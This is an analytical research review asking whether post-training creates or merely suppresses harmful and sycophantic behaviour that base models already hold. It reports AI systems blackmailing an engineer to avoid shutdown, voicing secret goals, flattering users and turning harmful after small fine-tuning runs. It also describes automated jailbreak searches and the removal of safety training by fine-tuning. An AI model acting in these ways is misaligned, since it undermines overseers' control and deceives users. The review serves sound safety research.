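An assistant may produce more harm than its base model merely because it is better at producing anything. The chance that a request yields a useful harmful answer is

P(useful harmful answer) = P(model tries to answer) × P(answer is useful, if it tries)

Post-training could make a model far less willing to answer harmful requests but slightly more dangerous, because the answers it does give are more useful. Suppose a base model tries to answer 70% of harmful requests and 10% of those attempts are useful, while the assistant trained from it tries to answer only 10% but 80% of those attempts are useful. The base model then gives useful answers to 7% of harmful requests and the assistant to 8%.

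A study of safety training in Hausa, a West African language, shows how poor ability can pass for good behaviour. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with none of the study's fine-tuning "refused" all 500 harmful prompts. A judge rated 96.2% of these refusals as low in quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts. The paper attributes most of the apparent safety to the model's weak Hausa. It did help with about a quarter of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones, so there may have been some real caution as well, unless the harmful prompts were harder. (The paper calls this the base model, but may mean only that its own training had not started.)

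In a milder case, raters found the SFT model the least toxic of all the models that Ouyang and colleagues tested, including InstructGPT. They also liked its text least and found it the least connected to the prompt. The researchers suspected that the SFT model was writing very short or degenerate replies. Anyone who looked only at toxicity would have concluded that the preference stage made the model worse.

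Instruction-following is a separate confound from ability, because it affects how much work it takes to get a model to attempt an answer, rather than how good the answer is. This confound made InstructGPT's greater toxicity on request hard to interpret. It also applies to Anthropic's study, where crowdworkers could only converse with the models, a format that suits an assistant. The RLHF model's resistance in that study is more impressive because this format should have made attacks on it easier.

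Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones of similar difficulty helps with both confounds. If a base model writes a working harmless program on 20% of requests and the assistant trained from it does so on 80%, general improvement alone would predict a fourfold rise in working harmful programs. A larger rise would suggest that post-training had made the model more willing to do harm, and a smaller one that it had made the model less willing. The fourfold rise would matter for misuse either way, but it would come from the same training that makes the model useful, not from raters rewarding bad behaviour.

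### Recent measurements

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that put equal effort into attacking a base model and its post-trained version are hard to find. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) compares the two using 200 harmful requests. All three base models refused a noticeable share, and their post-trained versions refused more. The paper suggests that developers now filter pretraining data for safety or add examples of safe behaviour to it. The requests were made directly, with no attempt to overcome refusals, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much effort it takes to elicit bad behaviour.

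Other recent studies use equal effort to elicit bad behaviour from many finished models but leave out the base models. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tests four generations of Google's Gemma, first with plain harmful requests and then with an automated search for prompts that elicit harmful responses.

| Model | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, with search | Any answer that was not a refusal, with search |
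|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The search raised the rate of harmful answers roughly three- or fourfold in every generation, so a test without it badly understates what a determined user can get. The last column shows that half or more of the answers that were not refusals were not harmful either, though an earlier version of the paper had counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, but without data on the base models we can't tell whether its post-training was weaker or its base model was worse.

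Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, ran 32 models through the same set of tests, making 4.6 million requests. They concluded that post-training and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) may systematically weaken safety. This does not establish the increase account, because the study did not compare the models with their base models, and a model can lose some of its safety training while remaining safer than its base model. Anthropic's 2022 experiment is still the closest to a direct test of elicitability.

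### How quickly safety training comes undone

Another measure of effort is the amount of further training needed to bring a behaviour back, which is often very small. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They attribute this fragility to safety training that mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

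A hundred examples can't teach a model the facts and skills needed to answer hundreds of varied requests. The model must have had them already, so fast relapse is good evidence that safety training leaves the capacity for bad behaviour in place. It is much weaker evidence about how the base model behaved. Training on a hundred replies in verse might make an assistant answer in verse just as quickly, even if the base model didn't usually do so.

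After fine-tuning on the hundred examples, the assistant's rate was 88%, above the untouched base model's 69%. But the same fine-tuning would probably have raised the base model's rate too, so researchers would have to test that before interpreting the relapse. If the base model's rate rose to 95%, some of the assistant's safety training would have survived. If it rose to 88%, the fine-tuning would only have undone the safety training. If it rose to just 75%, the assistant would be easier to corrupt than the base model, as the increase account predicts, though the assistant's greater skill at answering could also explain the difference.

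Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied relapse in more detail in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained copies of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Safety fell quickly at first, then levelled off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

Their explanation is that a model holds on to what it learned from large datasets and gives up what it learned from small ones. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where a stiff spring stretches less than a soft one under the same pull. For each dataset i,

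(size of dataset i) × (how far the model moves away from dataset i) ≈ the same constant

Here "how far" means the change in KL divergence between the model and the dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, a little further fine-tuning moves the model 10,000 times as far from the safety data as from the pretraining data. However, the proof assumes the model learned all the datasets together, while in practice the harmful examples come last. It also assumes the data has a particular statistical shape, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation.

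One of their results doesn't fit a simple return to the base model. Copies that had seen more safe examples started out safer but ended up less safe after the unsafe training. If all the copies were returning to the same base model, those with more safety training should have ended up at least as safe as the others. The result is perhaps the closest thing to experimental support for the Waluigi effect. But every copy had seen at least 1,000 safe examples, so the experiment can't show whether safety training made the model easier to corrupt than the base model.

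The researchers also reversed the order, training models to write negative film reviews and then positive ones, and these models rebounded too. So relapse doesn't show that the base model has a hidden leaning towards bad behaviour, because the same reasoning would give it hidden leanings towards both kinds of review. A better explanation would be that the base model is somewhere in the middle and both kinds of training change it only shallowly.

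*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a fairer comparison, in which researchers fine-tuned several versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data. These included Meta's original and versions whose refusals had been removed before the researchers added their own safety training. Once at least 20% of the data was harmful, all the versions scored between 0.66 and 0.87 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuning therefore weakened different kinds of safety training to a similar degree. But every version was derived from the Instruct model, so the experiment still lacks a base model.

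Changing the pretraining data could test whether a model that relapses under fine-tuning moves back towards what it learned in pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) added safety material to that data, including harmful web pages rewritten as conversations in which an assistant declines and explains why. If relapse does work this way, a model pretrained on such conversations should stay safer under further fine-tuning than one made safe only through instruction tuning. A fair test would train both models on the same number of refusals, so that only the timing differed.

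## Evidence from pretraining data and internal representations

To test whether a behaviour comes from pretraining, researchers can change the pretraining text, apply the same post-training as before, and see whether the finished assistants differ. They can also search a base model for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the behaviour, which takes less compute. Such patterns appear very early in pretraining, but a model can represent a behaviour that it rarely shows.

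### Changing what models read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a phase called midtraining. The training data about AI differed between models. One model was trained on the ordinary mix. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most documents about AI, along with those about sinister fictional machines, and replaced them with other text, which affected about 9% of the pretraining documents.

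The researchers trained the remaining models on the ordinary mix plus synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and either misbehaves or behaves well. These documents imitated research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. In the main versions, they made up about 1% of the text throughout training. In others, the researchers added them only near the end.

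The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. In the prompts, the researchers told each base model that it was an AI. They measured how often each model picked the bad option, then gave all the models the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs.

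The table gives the results for the 2,671 questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents also covered. "At the end" means during a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The middle column comes from tests in which the system prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, the closest match to the base models' prompts.

| Text about AI | Bad option, base model | After SFT and DPO | After SFT and DPO, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
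|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

Pretraining text clearly affected the finished assistants. Adding good examples throughout pretraining lowered the base model's rate by 35.5 points compared with the ordinary one, and 28.6 points of that gap remained after post-training. With other system prompts, less of the gap remained, but always at least 61%. The good examples also helped on the other 1,503 questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, cutting the base model's rate from 40% to 6%.

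When the bad examples ran throughout training, the base model was 6 points worse than the ordinary one, but after post-training it was 14 points better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target, and cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which makes a similar argument about toxic text. But they can't explain why the same model's rate had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on bad examples. They trained only one model per condition, so chance may have played a part. Bad examples added at the end did make the assistant worse.

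The effect of this post-training on misbehaviour depended on the base model. With the same data and methods, the rate fell from 73.5% to 47.5% in one model and rose from 0.9% to 14.4% in another. A study of only the first model would have supported the view that post-training suppresses misbehaviour that was already there, while a study of only the second would have supported the view that it increases misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues attribute the increases to the safety data, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests rather than deception or power-seeking. On this reading, post-training partly overwrote what the model had learned about AIs without replacing it with anything as specific.

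The benefit from good examples probably overstates what ordinary text can do. For each covered question, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation. More general stories about kind and reliable AIs worked much less well. The released assistants OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B, trained without any of these documents, picked the bad option about 13% of the time, so special pretraining text isn't the only way to reach a low rate. The models only chose between written options, and nobody tested what they would do as agents.

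Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on a personality test that covered narcissism and psychopathy. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly.

Removing text was less effective than adding it. The filtered base model picked the bad option 14 points less often than the ordinary one, but after post-training the gap was between 4 and 10 points, depending on the system prompt. One possible reason is that filtering out text about deceptive AI also removes text about why an AI should avoid deception. Tice and colleagues note that *Safety Pretraining*, discussed in the previous section, also found some toxic text useful, because a model needs it to learn what to avoid.

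Filtering pretraining data works better for removing technical knowledge than for preventing behaviour such as lying or flattery. Tice and colleagues cite *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which found that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical subject. A model can't explain a procedure it has never learned, but it can lie or flatter without any special knowledge.

### Where Claude's blackmail came from

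Anthropic had to explain a similar failure in a much more capable model. In 2025 it published tests in which models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas and could read and send emails. In the best-known test, the model receives information that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for such behaviour. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have generalised badly, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story behaves. They now think the gap is largely responsible, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools.

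Anthropic put this more strongly on X, in a post quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. It blamed the behaviour on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and said that post-training "wasn't making it worse" but wasn't making it better either. On this account, the behaviour was already there before post-training but had gone unnoticed.

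Several experiments support Anthropic's view. The company's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, reports that a scaled-down version of the safety training, run on a smaller model, reduced harmful actions in these tests only slightly before progress stopped. Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

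The researchers then trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs. After the same light chat training, a model trained on this material blackmailed in 19% of runs, compared with 65% for one that was not, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, models that behaved better before reinforcement learning continued to behave better throughout it.

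The experiment with documents shows that the text a model is trained on can change how often it blackmails people. It doesn't show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, because training can reduce a behaviour without removing its original cause. To test that, Anthropic would have to remove those stories from pretraining and measure blackmail afterwards. Tice and colleagues did something close to this with a far smaller model and a multiple-choice test, and filtering helped only moderately.

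The evidence against the other two explanations is also uneven. Kutasov and colleagues argue that if post-training had caused the misbehaviour, it should have increased during their reinforcement learning runs, but it fell. But those runs used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, and the scaled-down run also concentrated on safety data. They can provide evidence that safety training didn't reward blackmail, but little evidence that training for other abilities didn't. MacDiarmid and colleagues, at the same company, had already shown that reinforcement learning on coding tasks can produce broad misbehaviour, at least in a model that knows how to cheat.

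The argument also relies on these interventions and has no blackmail rate for the untouched base model, so it can't distinguish between the two forms of the pre-existing account. The effect of the name favours the suppressed form. If Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better as Claude because of its safety training, then that training improved its behaviour somewhat, contrary to the post on X.

Anthropic later eliminated the blackmail, but its first attempt shows that such a fix can be narrow. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% only to 15%. Rewriting the replies so that the assistant discussed its values lowered the rate to 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar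 situations. A follow-up on Anthropic's research blog explored a wider range of simulated deployments and found further harmful behaviour.

### How to find a direction and steer with it

Experiments with pretraining text are rare because training each model takes so much computation. For the models above, a single run took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Examining the activations of an existing model takes much less. Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. At any layer, they form a list of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions in this space that control character traits such as flattering users or making up facts. Yang and colleagues used a direction of this kind to score training data for sycophancy.

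Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted the method to base models:

1. They wrote prompts that bring out a trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions such as "be evil", so the prompts described a character called Alex who intends harm and asked what Alex would do on finding a neighbour's wallet.
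2. The model continued each prompt, and another model scored the continuations for the trait and for coherence. The researchers discarded incoherent text and text that failed to show the intended trait.
3. They averaged the activations at one layer over the continuations that showed the trait, did the same for the opposite, and subtracted:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation with its opposite

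4. To test the result, they added a multiple of v to the model's activations while it answered new, neutral prompts. This is called steering:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, ‖v‖ is the length of v, and μ is the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. The number c is therefore the size of the researchers' change to the activation, as a fraction of μ.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for evil continuations and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then v is (2, 0), and steering raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged. If the model's answers then become more evil, the direction can cause the trait as well as accompany it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran control tests with random and shuffled directions, because any large disturbance might change what a model writes.

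### Early directions and later behaviour

They applied this to 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. These directions may have existed earlier, since the method can't find one until the model writes coherent text. The evil direction reached its full steering effect after roughly 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction had barely emerged by the end.

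Directions taken from the base model also worked on the finished assistant, and even very early ones had some effect. In Apertus 8B, which was trained on different data with a different recipe, directions were present at the earliest available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. They mostly worked on the finished assistant too, although directions for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect.

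The directions continued to change during pretraining. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those at the end. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space this large, so 0.3 is well above chance but far from identical. The model's responses when prompted to be evil also became more sadistic as pretraining went on.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and that post-training "only tunes its volume". But the dispute about RLHF is largely about how much a model shows a behaviour. If post-training raises sycophancy from 10% of conversations to 60%, users will notice, and the increase will be a problem for them even though the direction existed before post-training.

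Their measurements show that a base model can represent evil and write evil text when steered, yet hardly ever do so otherwise. Without steering, its answers to neutral prompts scored 1.6 out of 100 for evil on average. Steering raised the score by about 13 points. The strength of a direction also didn't track how reliably the model showed the trait on request. Directions from checkpoints that often failed to produce the trait could steer as strongly as directions from later checkpoints.

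The effects of steering are an equally poor guide to what post-training did. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering along directions for evil and sycophancy had less effect after DPO, and they describe this as suppression. For sycophancy, this conflicts with nearly all the evidence on the model's behaviour. OLMo 3 7B became more sycophantic during DPO in tests by both Yang and colleagues and Blank and colleagues.

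The conflict may arise because the steering test measures the difference between the steered and unsteered scores. Suppose a model scores 20 for sycophancy without steering and 70 with it, an effect of 50. After DPO, it scores 50 without steering and 80 with it. The effect has fallen to 30 because steering had less room to raise the score, even though the model has become much more sycophantic. A smaller steering effect therefore doesn't imply a rarer behaviour, though it is unknown whether the scores changed this way in OLMo 3. The problem is less likely for evil, whose unsteered score starts near zero.

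The label "sycophancy" may also cover both habits learned in pretraining and habits added in post-training. In the continuations used to find that direction, the models seldom offered emotional reassurance, perhaps partly because of the prompts. In Yang and colleagues' study, emotional reassurance was one of the habits that grew most during post-training, whereas accepting doubtful premises was mostly there before. A direction that covers accepting doubtful premises is therefore weak evidence about where emotional reassurance comes from.

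Yao and colleagues' base models fit the same distinction, since they registered a speaker's credibility but seldom gave way to a bare objection. A model can represent that a user disagrees, and even contain a direction for pleasing people, without giving way.

### What DPO leaves behind

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal components of GPT-2 medium, a small base model, before and after preference training. The researchers found vectors in the model's weights that push its output towards toxic words, then trained it with DPO on pairs in which the less toxic text was preferred. The model became less toxic, but the vectors were still there. DPO had changed the activations so that they triggered the vectors less often, and when the researchers made the vectors easier to trigger, the toxicity came back.

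*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a later study of four models including GPT-2 medium, found this explanation incomplete. Reducing the toxic neurons' activation accounted for less than a quarter of the drop in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across many other neurons, some of which contributed less to the toxic direction while others counteracted it. These results don't suggest that DPO erased the models' ability to produce toxic text.

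For toxicity, these findings are good evidence for incomplete suppression, and they help explain why fine-tuning can undo safety training so quickly. The case is convincing because the researchers measured toxicity before and after DPO and found that it fell. The vectors alone wouldn't have shown suppression, since they would have been equally "pre-existing" in a model that became more toxic. The researchers also deliberately targeted toxicity with their preference pairs, so the result doesn't show what DPO does to behaviours that its data doesn't address or accidentally rewards.

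### A bad character that fine-tuning can bring out

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a case where further training made a model behave much worse through something that was probably already there. Training a model to write insecure code, for example, can lead it to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-4o with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

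*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) summarises a study which found that several features became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly, and steering with it could increase or reduce that misbehaviour. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

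This suggests that fine-tuning could have strengthened a representation of malicious characters that the model had already formed by reading about them. However, GPT-4o had not behaved this way before the fine-tuning, so the training made the behaviour more common, and only the underlying representation seems to have existed already. The study also concerns training on bad examples, so it shows how ordinary preference training could make a model worse, but not that it does so in this way.

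### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic propose a general interpretation of such findings, the persona selection model. On this view, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. The effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. A programmer who slips security holes into someone's code is probably malicious or careless in other ways, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. If the prompt asks for insecure code, the same answer is evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions, and the wider misbehaviour doesn't appear.

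Besides emergent misalignment, Marks and colleagues cite evidence from inside the models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the assistant made from it. Other researchers found a direction that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters, and it existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. They are probably right, but they had supplied the idea of a secret goal themselves, so the example is evidence that the model can produce such a goal but not that it tends to.

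The persona selection model sounds like a version of the pre-existing account, but it is compatible with large increases in bad behaviour. Treat post-training as evidence about which character is speaking:

odds of a character after training = odds before × how much better that character explains the training answers

Suppose a base model's Assistant has a 10% probability of being a flatterer and is otherwise a blunt adviser. It is then trained on ten warm answers, each 1.5 times as likely to come from a flatterer as from a blunt adviser. Together, the answers multiply the odds of a flatterer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which raises the probability to about 87%. Users would meet a flatterer nearly nine times as often, even though nobody rewarded flattery and no new character appeared. Real training doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the calculation shows that selecting an existing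 character and making its behaviour more common can be the same event.

We therefore can't use this interpretation to decide between the two accounts without measuring behaviour before and after training. It is more useful for suggesting why a behaviour increased. If SFT examples sound like they were written by someone eager to please, training on them could lead a model to flatter users even if the examples contain no flattery. This would fit the finding that so much sycophancy appears at the SFT stage, but no one has yet tested this explanation for sycophancy directly.

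Marks and colleagues acknowledge that post-training creates some new representations, and that these may be harder for current methods to interpret. If so, researchers will mostly find those reused from pretraining. They are also unsure whether the Assistant's character explains all of an AI system's behaviour.

Their explanation is also hard to disprove. They attribute humanlike behaviour to the character, and bizarre behaviour, such as a model contradicting itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8, to the network's failure to portray the character well. Each attribution is reasonable, but together they leave few observations that could count against the explanation. One possible example is that OLMo 2 may tend to follow whichever answer came last, which would explain some of its sycophancy without reference to a character.

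The experimental evidence is also more mixed than Marks and colleagues suggest. They cite Tice and colleagues as showing that more text about badly behaved AI leads to a worse assistant. That happened when the text was added late in training, but when it was included throughout, the finished assistant was better than one trained on ordinary text. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail fits the persona selection model more closely, but Marks and Olah also helped write it, so it is not independent evidence.

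## A study design that would separate the explanations

No study described so far has measured a behaviour in the base model, trained copies that differ only in the reward, and then put equal effort into eliciting the behaviour from each copy. Researchers could now do this for one behaviour using public models.

The study would test whether a model agrees with a user's factual mistake, such as the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Agreement would count only if the model answers correctly when asked the same question neutrally.

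### The lineage and its hidden assistants

The study needs a model whose developer has released the base version, a checkpoint from every stage of post-training, and the data and code. OLMo 3 7B qualifies because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists all of these as released. Researchers would measure the behaviour in the base model, after SFT, after the preference stage and in the final model, then train their own copies.

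Even this base model may have learned from the output of assistants trained with RLHF. After the main pretraining run, its developers trained it on 100 billion tokens of selected text that deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. The web text may also contain chatbot transcripts. If the base model agrees with users' mistakes, it may have learned to do so from those assistants. The result would then appear to support the pre-existing account, even though the behaviour came from RLHF on other models. Researchers should also test a checkpoint from before this midtraining phase and search the public pretraining data for transcripts. A jump in sycophancy during midtraining would point to the instruction data as a possible cause.

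They could test that suspicion by repeating midtraining without the instruction data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which researchers restarted a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from the end of pretraining and ran 50 billion tokens of midtraining in the original order, replacing some of the text. Removing transcripts from the main pretraining data would be much harder because it would require a new pretraining run. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

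SFT data may also pass on habits from other models' preference training. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reasoning version of OLMo 3 learned from about 2.3 million answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two post-trained models. Researchers should therefore fine-tune two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from such models and one with answers people wrote without a chatbot. If only the copy trained on machine-written answers becomes sycophantic, it may have inherited the habit from those models' preference training. If both do, inheritance can't be the whole explanation.

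### Training arms that differ only in the reward

For the preference stage, the SFT checkpoint generates two answers to every prompt and people choose the better one. Taking both answers from the same model prevents the problem that Blank and colleagues found in OLMo 3's preference data, where the answers labelled as better tended to come from a more sycophantic model.

Each arm of the experiment then uses the same prompts and answers with different labels.

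| Arm | Starting model | Which answer the label favours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | SFT checkpoint | The raters' choice |
| Agreement-neutral | SFT checkpoint | The raters' choice, or a coin toss if only one answer agrees with the user |
| Random | SFT checkpoint | A coin toss |
| Little SFT, standard | Base model after 1,000 examples | The raters' choice |
| Little SFT, random | Base model after 1,000 examples | A coin toss |

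The difference between the standard and agreement-neutral arms estimates the effect of the raters' direct preference for agreement. The difference between the agreement-neutral and random arms estimates the effect of their other preferences. Any change in the random arm comes from the training process itself, as with the placebo rewards discussed earlier.

The agreement-neutral arm has two weaknesses. Its coin tosses also remove the reward for agreeing with users who are right, so the tests must include such users. Raters who like agreement may also like a warm tone, and rewarding that tone could increase sycophancy in this arm too, even if the labels never reward agreement itself.

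The arms with little SFT test whether the preference stage can produce sycophancy without long SFT first. They still need some SFT, because a base model without any may continue the user's message instead of answering it. People should write the 1,000 SFT examples, and no user in them should state a belief. OLMo 3's developers have also released models trained directly from the base model by reinforcement learning on maths and code. If those models become more sycophantic, neither SFT nor preference training at this stage can be the cause.

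Researchers should run the arms with DPO and again with reinforcement learning, because a placebo works differently in each. For a pair with a coin-toss label, DPO's average loss is

½ · [ −log σ(m) − log σ(−m) ]

where m is β times the change, since the start of training, in the log odds of one answer over the other. This is smallest when m is 0, so random labels give DPO no reason to move the model, apart from whatever it memorises of particular tosses. Reinforcement learning can move a model even with random rewards, as the maths experiments suggest. Its random arm should toss a new coin for every answer the model writes. A reward model trained on random labels would be a poor placebo, since it would have arbitrary but consistent preferences.

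The training is feasible outside a large company. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, ran SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on OLMo 3 7B with the public datasets. The DPO run used eight processors.

### Rules for measuring

The study should test every checkpoint in the same three formats: a plain transcript, a transcript that opens with a few neutral exchanges, and the finished assistant's chat format. Otherwise a change of format can look like an effect of training. In their test of social sycophancy, Yang and colleagues gave base models a plain question-and-answer prompt and later checkpoints the chat format, so the jump at SFT may partly reflect the change of prompt. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by running every checkpoint in two formats.

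Researchers should apply the same coherence filter to all checkpoints. If they discard only the base model's garbled replies, they compare its best replies with the assistant's typical ones. They should also publish the share of replies they discard, because the remaining replies may be the ones most like an assistant's.

Each message containing a mistake needs two controls. The first is the same question without the mistake, to identify models that would have given the wrong answer anyway. Yao and colleagues included a comparable control in their conversation tests, a follow-up that only asked for the final answer. The second is a message in which the user is right, to identify models that score well by contradicting everyone.

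The study should sample replies at the settings people normally use. Blank and colleagues had each model give its single most likely answer, which is fine for comparing models but doesn't measure how often a behaviour occurs.

The researchers score ordinary prompts and deliberate attempts at elicitation separately, because an average of the two would depend on how many of each they included. For the deliberate attempts, they search for a persuasive user message separately for each checkpoint, since a message that works on an assistant may have little effect on a base model. Every search has the same limits, for example 200 tries using 300 practice questions. The researchers then use the best message once on each of 3,000 new questions. They exclude direct orders to agree, because these would mostly measure obedience.

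The study should not count a question as a failure whenever the model gives in on at least one of many attempts. A model that gives in at random on 5% of attempts would give in at least once in 20 attempts on 64% of questions, even if no message had any particular effect on it.

Researchers should also compare checkpoints on questions whose answers they hold equally firmly. Without this, they could mistake greater confidence for less deference.

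Whoever scores the replies should not know which checkpoint wrote them. Blinding is imperfect because a base model's uneven style can identify it, so people should check a sample of the scores for each checkpoint. Suppose the true rate of agreement is 1% in both the base model and the assistant, and an automatic judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 3% of the base model's other replies and 1% of the assistant's. The measured rates would be about 4% and 2%, so post-training would seem to have halved the rate even though it had no effect.

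Finally, the researchers should publish their predictions, main comparisons and exclusion rules before they see any results. A commenter on the Waluigi claim proposed this in 2023, along with blind tests of base and fine-tuned models. The study has several formats, arms and kinds of prompt, so the researchers could make dozens of comparisons. Even if training had no effect, 20 comparisons at the 5% level would produce one statistically significant result by chance, on average.

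### How many prompts, and how many runs

The number of prompts needed per model to tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₂ is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
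| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The formula assumes that each model gets different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. If every prompt that triggers the behaviour in the model with the 1% rate also triggers it in the model with the 2% rate, about 780 prompts are enough.

If the study finds no cases, it should also report an upper bound on the true rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% with n = 3,000 gives a p of about 0.1%. So a base model that never agrees with a mistake in 3,000 trials may still do so about once in a thousand conversations.

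Rewordings of one question are not independent trials. If the results for m versions of each question have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of trials is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Blank and colleagues tested 1,000 questions with 11 objections each. If ρ were 0.3, their 11,000 conversations would carry about as much information as 2,750 independent ones.

Each arm needs several training runs, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance and testing on more prompts doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose the sycophancy rate has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across runs. With three runs per arm, the arms' averages must differ by about 6.8 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. With five runs per arm, a difference of about 4.4 points is enough.

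### From results to conclusions

The comparison between the base model and the final model decides between the accounts.

| Ordinary prompts, base → final | Deliberate elicitation, base → final | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Increase account |
| Rises | No change | Increase account, for prevalence only |
| No change | Rises | Increase account, for elicitability only |
| No change | No change | Pre-existing account, unnoticed form |
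| Falls, but not to zero | Falls or no change | Pre-existing account, suppressed form |
| Falls | Rises | Mixed: rarer in ordinary use but easier to bring out |
| Rises | Falls | Mixed: more common by default but harder to increase on purpose |
| Direction depends on the format | Any | No general conclusion, only one for each format |

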